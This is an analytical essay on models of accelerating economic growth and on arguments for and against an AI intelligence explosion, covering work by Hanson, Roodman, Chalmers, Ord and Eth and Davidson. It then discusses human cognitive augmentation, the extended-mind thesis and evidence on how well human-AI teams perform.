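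Hanson himself said that the evidence for this was weak. Two past transitions don't establish that there will be a third, and they allow more than one extrapolation of its size. The second speed-up was about a quarter the size of the first, so one could just as well expect the third to be a quarter the size of the second. Growth would then speed up by a factor of about 14, which would still be extraordinary, but the economy would double roughly once a year rather than every three weeks.

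If growth follows a hyperbola, it should speed up visibly for decades before the end, which would give people warning. Under Hanson's theory of growth modes, steady growth now is no evidence against a jump later, so the theory is hard to refute and hard to use for spotting warning signs.

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, returned to a single curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He assumed that the growth rate of world output, Y, is proportional to Y^B, and fitted this to estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is positive, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman added random shocks that build on one another, since a plague or a lucky invention affects what comes after it. With these shocks, the model gives a range of possible dates. The best estimate of B was about 0.55, so each doubling of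 output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. The median date for infinite output was 2047.

Without the shocks, the time remaining is 1 divided by B times the current growth rate. To reach infinity in 2047, the world economy would have needed to grow by about 6.5 percent in 2019, but it grew by about 3 percent. Starting from 3 percent, the same B gives a date around 2080, and even that assumes that growth starts accelerating again at once. Roodman did not expect infinite output. He took the result as a sign that the last century's steady growth may be unstable, and thought it could give way to collapse or explosion.

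### Weak ancient data and a recent slowdown

All these curves depend on figures that nobody recorded at the time. Ancient population totals are educated guesses, and ancient output is even harder to estimate. Hanson took the output series from the economist Brad DeLong (1998), who had noticed that population growth and income per head rose together between about 1850 and 1950. DeLong used that relation to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. The method is reasonable when there is nothing better, but the resulting output series is partly derived from the population series, so the two are not independent evidence of acceleration.

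The modern figures are far better, and they fit a hyperbola worst. World output grew at about 5 percent a year in the 1960s and about 3 percent in the 2010s. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon documented the slowdown in the United States, where output per hour of work grew by 2.8 percent a year between 1920 and 1970 and by 1.6 percent a year between 1970 and 2014. Gordon argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine transformed nearly every part of life, which each could do only once, and that computers had mainly changed communication, entertainment and the handling of information.

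Critics often object that official statistics omit much of the value of new products, particularly free ones such as search engines. Gordon answers that the statistics omitted at least as much before 1970. Nobody's measured income rose by the full value of not having to carry water into the house, or of having children survive infancy. That seems right, and mismeasurement would have to have become much worse for the measured slowdown to be an actual acceleration.

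Half a century of flat or falling growth is strong evidence against a single hyperbola. It is weaker evidence against Hanson's theory, which expects steady growth within a mode. Gordon's evidence is also about the past. He could identify which inventions had raised productivity, but this gives him no special ability to predict the next one.

### Putting AI workers in place of people

Kremer's mechanism suggests why the acceleration stopped. Ideas still make people richer, but richer people no longer have more children, so new ideas no longer lead to a larger population that could produce more of them. Kremer also discusses a variant by the economist Charles Jones in which new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The long-run growth rate of technology is then proportional to the population's, so technology can grow steadily only while the population keeps growing. With a stable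 population, people would still make discoveries, but these would add a smaller and smaller percentage to existing knowledge.

In a 2019 essay, reprinted as Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued that AI might restore the broken link between wealth and the number of researchers. He credited most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The old trend ended when people stopped turning extra wealth into extra children. But if a company could buy a machine that did a researcher's work, wealth would again produce researchers, and the new ones would not need twenty years to grow up. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a month before von Foerster's date, that world population was still finite and that hyperbolic growth had returned as a hypothesis about software.

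The supply of AI workers can grow much faster than the human population, which now increases by less than 1 percent a year. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. But much of that growth came from investors spending more on chips each year, and they cannot keep raising the share of the world's income that goes to chips. For Kremer's feedback loop to work with AI workers, they would have to earn enough to pay for more AI workers and be able to do nearly all kinds of work. If people were still needed for an essential tenth of the work, the supply of people would soon limit total output.

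Even in a closed loop, each round of improvement would take time. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can head for infinity at a finite date only if each round takes less time than the last, with the time approaching zero. The time needed to build chip factories and power stations limits this growth, much as the nine months of pregnancy limit population growth. Ord does not think this requirement makes hyperbolic models useless, because such a model could accurately describe a very large rise in capability before breaking down. Factories are slow to build, however, and an economy that depends on them may never come near hyperbolic growth. Software takes much less time to copy and revise, so the more dramatic forecasts concentrate on AI systems that improve AI research.

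## The intelligence explosion argument

I. J. Good gave the basic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

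In Chalmers's account of the middle step, a machine designed by people is no better than the best machine people can design. If it is more intelligent than people, it is also a better designer, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. But this doesn't establish how large each improvement will be, and even an endless series of improvements can add up to very little.

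### Three premises

In Chalmers's terms, "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

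"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that a computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers answers that the argument does not need a conventional computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a machine that uses them too. The philosopher John Searle objected that a perfect imitation of a mind might understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this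 objection by defining intelligence through behaviour, since a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Progress since 2010 has made the first premise much easier to accept, although little of that progress came from brain emulation.

The second premise depends on how people create AI. Chalmers expects them to use an extendible method, meaning one that they can improve to get more intelligent results. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot improve the method to produce a superhuman child. Developers can improve programming and machine learning by refining the program or training a larger model. Emulation is less clearly extendible, since a faithful copy of a brain might run faster than the original but would think no better.

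Chalmers defends the third premise with a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows about 117-fold in 50 generations. If each gain is instead half the size of the last (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first. Good's argument applies equally to both cases, so it cannot establish an explosion without something like the proportionality thesis.

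### When the loop speeds up

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the difference with a toy model in which AI does all the research and the hardware never changes. The model starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers.

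Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18 papers and takes four researchers four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but progress slows down. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, the second takes 1.5 months and the third about 1.1. Each doubling is 25 percent shorter than the one before, so infinitely many fit into eight months. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers, the boundary between these two cases, the result is ordinary exponential growth.

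The continuous version of this model uses one equation. If A is the capability of AI, then

dA/dt = kA^r

where k is a constant and r determines how strongly capability feeds back into progress.

| r | What doubling A does to the speed of progress | Growth of A |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | halves it | with the square root of time |
| 0 | nothing | linear |
| 1/2 | multiplies it by 1.41 | eventually with the square of time |
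| 1 | doubles it | exponential |
| 2 | quadruples it | hyperbolic, infinite at a finite date |

Growth is hyperbolic whenever r is above 1. The time left until it reaches infinity is 1 divided by the product of (r − 1) and the current growth rate. The same formula applies to Roodman's model of world output without its random shocks.

To find out what r might be, researchers borrow the equation from Charles Jones's 1995 theory of growth:

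dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ measures the returns to labour. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, growth is slower than exponential.

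AI changes this by making labour depend on A. If A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the available computing power, the number of AI researchers is proportional to C × A. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

So r is 1 + λ − β, and it exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies progress by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of new ideas divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger, the growth rate rises with every doubling and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research: the number of times that software doubles when research effort doubles. The loop accelerates if this ratio is above 1. (Much of the literature calls the ratio r as well, although it is a different number from the exponent.)

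Ord points out that an equation of this kind, strictly speaking, describes an explosion of labour, because it predicts ever more AI researchers of the same quality. It does not model the growth of intelligence itself, and so may understate what would happen, since AI systems could also work on making their successors cleverer.

### A blow-up after 17 months

Chan, Winter and colleagues put numbers into this equation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI research, and assumed that software improvements now double training efficiency every 4.5 months.

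A 4.5-month doubling time corresponds to a growth rate of 0.154 a month. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so the time to infinity is 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 16.7 months. This calculation uses the 4.5 months only to set the initial growth rate. Because growth speeds up during the first doubling, that doubling takes 3.9 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as Li and colleagues calculate, the time to infinity is 19 months. In both cases, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

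Chan and colleagues' own figure of about 17 months is for when AI progress becomes ten times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The 19-month curve reaches infinity two months later, but they don't forecast infinite progress, and they think the model breaks down in those last two months. Researchers must solve some problems in sequence, and hardware can run only so fast. Economists have also tested such equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year, so even the tenfold speed-up is far outside the range of the evidence.

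The value of λ is odd as well. Jones's theory keeps λ at 1 or below, but a value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. The data give a better estimate of the ratio of λ to β than of either number alone, so a correction to λ should probably keep that ratio fixed. With λ lowered to 1, β then becomes 0.72 and the curve reaches infinity after about 23 months. Lowering λ to 1 while leaving β at 1.01 would remove the explosion.

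The calculation starts only when AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. These figures imply that the AI workforce at that point could equal 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI systems as good as top researchers cost no more to run than today's. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. They expect falling costs to remove this limit fairly soon.

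### The length of each round

Ord asks whether growth that is faster than exponential must always reach infinity at some date. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r it must, but that is a peculiarity of raising A to a power. Suppose instead that the speed of progress is any function f(A). Climbing a small step dA takes dA/f(A) of time, so the whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

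The curve reaches infinity at a finite date if this integral is finite and f(A) stays positive. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

The equation dA/dt = A log A does not meet this condition, because the integral is infinite. Its growth rate, log A, rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, but A is finite at every date. If A starts at 10, it squares itself at regular intervals, to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. This equation could apply if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Ord found that Kurzweil had preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

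In continuous equations, this kind of growth falls in a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Ord argues that it becomes the normal case once a model includes the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. Developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one.

If every round of improvement takes the same time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by any date, however large the improvements are. Li and colleagues also found that any fixed delay in the loop prevents this. They modelled improvements that arrive at random times as well.

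The result changes if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. Suppose the first round takes two months and each round improves capability by 20 percent. In the table, the rounds either stay at two months or are each 10 percent shorter than the one before.

| Rounds completed | Capability | Months elapsed, fixed rounds | Months elapsed, each round 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
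| 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 20 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 38 | 40 | 17.6 |
| 40 | 1,470 | 80 | 19.7 |
| infinitely many | infinite | never | 20 |

With rounds of fixed length, n rounds take 2n months. With shrinking rounds, the total time is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 and so on, or 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 months. Capability would still become infinite after 20 months if each round added only a constant amount instead of 20 percent. However, the total time can grow without limit even when the rounds shrink towards zero, as it does if the nth round takes 2/n months (2 months, then 1, then two-thirds of a month, and so on).

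The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described the same effect in 1985. If computers double in speed with every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers, the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into four years.

In practice, something will stop the rounds from getting shorter. The final training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, they could cut the length of a run to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a more powerful system. The part used to shorten the run would not make the system more capable. Developers can also revise the tools and instructions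 around a model in seconds, without retraining it, but Ord expects such improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

Ord therefore expects an explosion, if one happens, to go through several phases. As AI takes over more of the research, rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off. In the example above, a round takes about a day after 39 rounds. If rounds could get no shorter, capability would still double every four days. Ord stresses that a simple tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would already bring a decade of progress every year.

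### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the proportionality thesis in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). In his view, the claim that machines will rapidly improve themselves far beyond human level is extraordinary, and its defenders have not provided the strong evidence it requires. He doubts it mainly because good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

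Even this steep fall in productivity would not have stopped a feedback loop. Over about 43 years, the workforce grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Transistor counts therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of researchers, well above the one doubling that a loop needs to accelerate. Eth and Davidson give similar figures of five to seven for the price of computing, though they think these may be too high. Their figures also count all research spending, including equipment, whereas AI researchers would supply only the labour.

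Chips are an unusually favourable case. For the United States economy as a whole, Bloom's figures imply a ratio of about a third, and a loop with that ratio would die out. Thorstad's argument is therefore right about many kinds of research, but judging whether it is right about AI software requires measurements of that field.

Thorstad also argues that performance tends to rise linearly while computing power rises exponentially, and chess is one of his examples. Ord's discussion of measurement shows a weakness in this evidence. Chess ratings use the logarithmic Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the true measure of ability, which weakens Thorstad's case but equally weakens any claim that AI has become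 exponentially more intelligent.

Software will also reach a ceiling. Eth and Davidson doubt that it is just above human level, because the brain learns with far less computation than AI does. They estimate that a person's learning up to productive adulthood takes about 10^24 operations, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used nearly 100 times as many. Such efficient learning is possible, since the brain does it, but that gives little idea of how soon anyone will discover how to do it on a silicon chip. Ord lists several earlier points at which an explosion could stall, including the limits of neural networks and of the available training data.

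### Experiments and tasks that AI cannot do

More researchers do not help much if they are all waiting for computers. AI research depends on experiments, and a software explosion by definition uses roughly the same hardware throughout. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this problem in 2025 with data on four AI companies. Their results depend on how large an experiment has to be to be informative. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the data suggest that a software explosion is impossible.

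Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a model the size of GPT-3 (a leading model of 2020) could be trained on a laptop, every researcher could run experiments of that size. However, they concede that experiments with small models may reveal little about much larger ones. Chan and colleagues make the same point about Whitfill and Wu's analysis, in which efficiency gains increase the size of the leading models as fast as they reduce the computing power a given experiment needs.

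A better reply is that small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also waste fewer experiments by finding bugs beforehand and stopping runs as soon as the result is clear. How much these methods would help is unknown. Eth and Davidson still think fixed hardware matters a good deal, and they lower their estimate of the returns to research from 1–4 to 0.5–2 because of it.

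Data is a similar constraint. Models can learn mathematics and programming from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow laboratory experiment. Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might not make a system good at tasks where there is no clear way to score the result. An explosion in software efficiency could therefore leave AI superhuman at some things and mediocre at others.

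Tasks that only people can do would also slow the loop. If AI did 95 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most 20 times as fast. Moving everyone to the remaining 5 percent would help, but after that the limit would rise only as AI took over more of those tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled automation and these bottlenecks for software and hardware together. Chan and colleagues report that the model allows an explosion in principle, despite the bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, so the result shows what would be sufficient for an explosion but not how likely one is.

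### Chips and factories as further loops

Even if software improvements stalled, AI could still speed up its own progress through hardware. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, describes three loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AI can write better AI software, design better chips and, with robots, build more chip factories. The table gives the group's rough estimates, which assume that AI does all the work in the loop and that no law or war interferes.

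| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | training new AI, months | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | adapting factories and making new chips, many months | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | building new factories, years | 80% | 10^5-fold with energy available on Earth |

Acceleration is about 75 percent likely if the software and chip technology loops combine, and about 90 percent likely if all three do. The last figure is high because robots that can build everything needed for more robots will double their numbers at a steady rate, and any improvement in their design makes the next doubling faster.

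This answers the objection that a software explosion would soon run into the limits of its hardware, but it gives up the speed that made the argument dramatic. If the three loops are strong enough only in combination, Forethought expects the explosion to begin at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024 and to become extremely fast only later. Governments would have years to notice new factories going up. Because the gap between 50 and 90 percent is wide, a person can also reasonably doubt a sudden explosion and still expect a slower one.

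### Weak estimates of the returns

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives the central estimate of the returns to research. Its ratios for three fields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The 90 percent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two extend below 1, so the data for those fields are compatible with a feedback loop that dies out.

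Earlier figures also vary widely. Eth and Davidson quote Epoch AI's estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Allowing for fixed hardware, they put the chance of a software explosion at 30 to 60 percent, if AI can do all the research and people do not intervene.

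These ranges cover only statistical error, and Chan and colleagues describe deeper problems with the data. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which doesn't capture how much work each person did. Computing power also grew rapidly over the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make them too low.

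Ho and Whitfill suggest that more historical evidence of the same kind will not settle the question. AI companies could learn much more by giving research teams different amounts of computing power or AI help and comparing their results. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They believe AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close to doing so.

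Ord shows that returns measured over a limited range, however accurately, cannot prove or rule out growth to infinity, because that depends on the whole future curve. But returns well above 1, together with rounds that were getting shorter, would be strong evidence that progress was about to speed up a great deal, which matters more in practice than whether the curve has a mathematical singularity.

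### What AI researchers think of the argument

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers about these scenarios in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Field, Douglas and Krueger had invited 182 people, some of them suggested by other participants, so those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. The results are therefore weak evidence about the field as a whole.

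Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Yet 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. They mentioned computing power most often, in 11 interviews, and a shortage of data in five. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many of these expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was recognising good ideas, since AI can easily produce many bad ones.

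Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw nothing that would stop AI from doing a PhD student's work, while a company researcher expected gradual, visible change, with no single moment when somebody got self-improvement working.

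The participants offered several explanations for the split. Company staff said that they had repeatedly seen confident predictions of failure turn out wrong, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. A participant familiar with universities said that raising the subject there could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some company staff added that firm believers often leave universities for the companies. More sceptical participants said that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors. These explanations may all be partly true. Field and colleagues finished their interviews before the rapid advances of 2026. Those advances have weakened the academics' doubts about whether AI can do original research more than their doubts about computing power and data.

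## Tools as extensions of the human mind

Good's argument is about a machine that is separate from its designers and overtakes them. But greater intelligence could also arrive in the form of better-equipped people. The case for expecting this has four premises:

1. People have always extended their abilities with tools, from tally marks to pocket calculators.
2. Some of these tools become part of how a person thinks.
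3. AI continues the series.
4. A person with a machine stays ahead of the machine alone.

If all four premises are true, machines need never overtake people, because the most capable thinker at any time will be a person with the latest tools. Hardly anyone disputes that people have always used tools. The premise about staying ahead is easy to leave out, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, since AI could be one more tool in the series and still be the first that works better without a user.

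### Licklider's partnership and Engelbart's system

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking for information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they would take.

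In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed dividing intellectual work between people and computers. People would set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle rare cases that nobody had planned for, while the computer searched, calculated and ran simulations. Users at the time had to define a problem completely, take it to a programmer and wait days for the answer. Licklider wanted a machine that could help people while they were still working out what to ask.

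He admitted that observing only himself gave weak evidence. As a rough calculation, if computers did the 85 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would go about 6.7 times as fast (1 divided by 0.15).

In one of the founding papers on human–computer partnership, Licklider compared the user and the computer to a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, different organisms that depend on each other, rather than treating the computer as an extension of its user. He thought machines might well outdo the brain at most things eventually, but that there would first be "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much important military thinking alone before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about 15 years to use the partnership, though he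 added that it could be 10 or 500.

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report by the engineer Douglas Engelbart, treated a person as part of a single system that also includes language, artefacts, methods and the training to use them. A shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. On this view, a new tool achieves little until people change their methods to suit it. For example, Engelbart imagined an electronic writing machine that would change how people wrote. Its main benefit would be letting them assemble new drafts from pieces of old ones, rather than faster typing.

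Engelbart also wanted researchers to build tools for their own work first, so that each improvement would help them make the next. This is the same feedback loop as in an intelligence explosion, except that it includes people.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) gave the best-known argument that some tools are literally part of the mind. They begin with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the head takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen just to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and the button does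 the same job outside the head. They conclude that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head also counts as thinking when it happens outside.

They extend this from processes to beliefs with two characters who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did as well, because the notebook guides his actions as memory guides hers. Four things make his case convincing:

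1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last of these criteria is necessary, since people might pick up some beliefs without noticing. They thought the Internet of 1998 would fail several of the criteria for most users.

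The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that something can be coupled to a process without being part of it. Warm air makes the metal strip in a thermostat bend, but the bending happens only in the strip. In the same way, a notebook could influence Otto's thinking without doing any of it. Adams and Aizawa also held that thoughts have meaning in themselves, whereas ink marks have meaning only because people agree on how to read them. They added that human memory has regular quirks that notebooks lack, such as better recall of the first and last items in a list.

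Clark replied that coupling was never supposed to make a notebook think. A single neuron doesn't think either, he argued, but it is part of a mind because of what it does in the larger system. He added that a Martian whose memory lacked the quirks of human memory could still have beliefs. His reply is a good answer to the charge that Clark and Chalmers confused the causes of thinking with the parts of a mind. It leaves open how closely an outside process has to resemble what a brain does, and philosophers have no agreed test for that.

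Many who reject the extended mind still accept that people depend heavily on their surroundings when they think. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls this position embedded cognition. The choice between the two views hardly affects forecasts of what people will be able to do, because Otto reaches the museum either way. It matters more to whether a greater intelligence would be the person's own. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, give the example of a calculator, which on the usual view merely does the sum for its user.

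### Whether an AI assistant qualifies

Clark thinks generative AI is the same kind of tool as notebooks and maps. In a 2025 passage quoted in Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’*, he wrote that the brain is "unconcerned about where and how things get done". But he also recommends what he calls extended cognitive hygiene, which *Doom Researching* (2026) explains as the critical habits that keep people's own thinking from degrading when they delegate some of it.

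These habits are hard to combine with Otto's automatic trust. An assistant on a phone is easy to reach, and a heavy user may consult it before most decisions, so it can meet the first two conditions as long as the connection works and the company keeps the service running. But Otto relies on his notebook without checking that its entries are correct, whereas a sensible user checks a language model's answers because it sometimes gives wrong ones with great confidence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended".

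These conditions give a careless user who believes everything a better claim to an extended mind than a careful one. This is odd but consistent, because the conditions are meant to identify beliefs, including false ones. A tool can therefore extend a mind without improving it.

Most of an assistant's answers also fail the condition that the user has accepted the information in the past, because the user has never seen them. An assistant that searches a person's own notes is close to Otto's notebook, while one that drafts a legal argument from scratch is more like a colleague. Clark and Chalmers allowed that another person could be part of someone's mind, as in an unusually interdependent couple, but only with a great deal of trust and reliance.

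The Tetris argument, which concerns processes and not stored beliefs, also seems hard to apply to an assistant. Turning a shape is one small step in the player's own thinking, while an assistant can do every step between the question and the answer. The user then has a conclusion without having reasoned towards it, so it seems a stretch to call the reasoning the user's own.

### People with machines against machines alone

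In 1993 Vinge suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and players soon tried the idea. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer, and they drew 3–3. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine could matter more than strength at chess. In a similar event in 2014, mixed teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42, though these totals are hard to interpret without the number of entrants of each kind.

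Chess programs have improved enormously since then. Correspondence players, who have days for each move and may consult programs freely, now draw nearly all their top-level games, and the person seems to add little or nothing. People with machines probably kept an advantage over machines alone for about 15 years after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue.

Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so it may be a poor guide to other work. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

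People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The first two rows of the table come from one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. The third row gives doctors' median scores for diagnostic reasoning with and without GPT-4, from a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues that Margondai and colleagues report.

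| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosis | 74% | 92% | 76% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If the human's errors were unrelated to the AI's, a pair that always knew which of the two to believe would have scored about 95 percent on the bird task and 88 percent on the review task. The actual pairs came fairly close to this limit on the bird task, but on the review task they would have done better by accepting every answer from the AI.

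*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update from the same research group, includes newer studies of generative AI and finds much the same. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 comparisons) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, from 171). The second figure is lower than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so the drop doesn't establish that combinations of people and AI are getting worse. Most of the 1,955 comparisons did not include AI working alone, so they support the claim that AI helps people but can't show whether people still improve on what AI does alone.

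Better training might improve some human–AI combinations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Combinations did somewhat better when participants got feedback on whether they had been right. When the AI explained its answers, combinations outperformed both the person and the AI working alone if participants also got this feedback, but did worse than the better of the two if they did not. The evidence is tentative because few of the experiments gave feedback.

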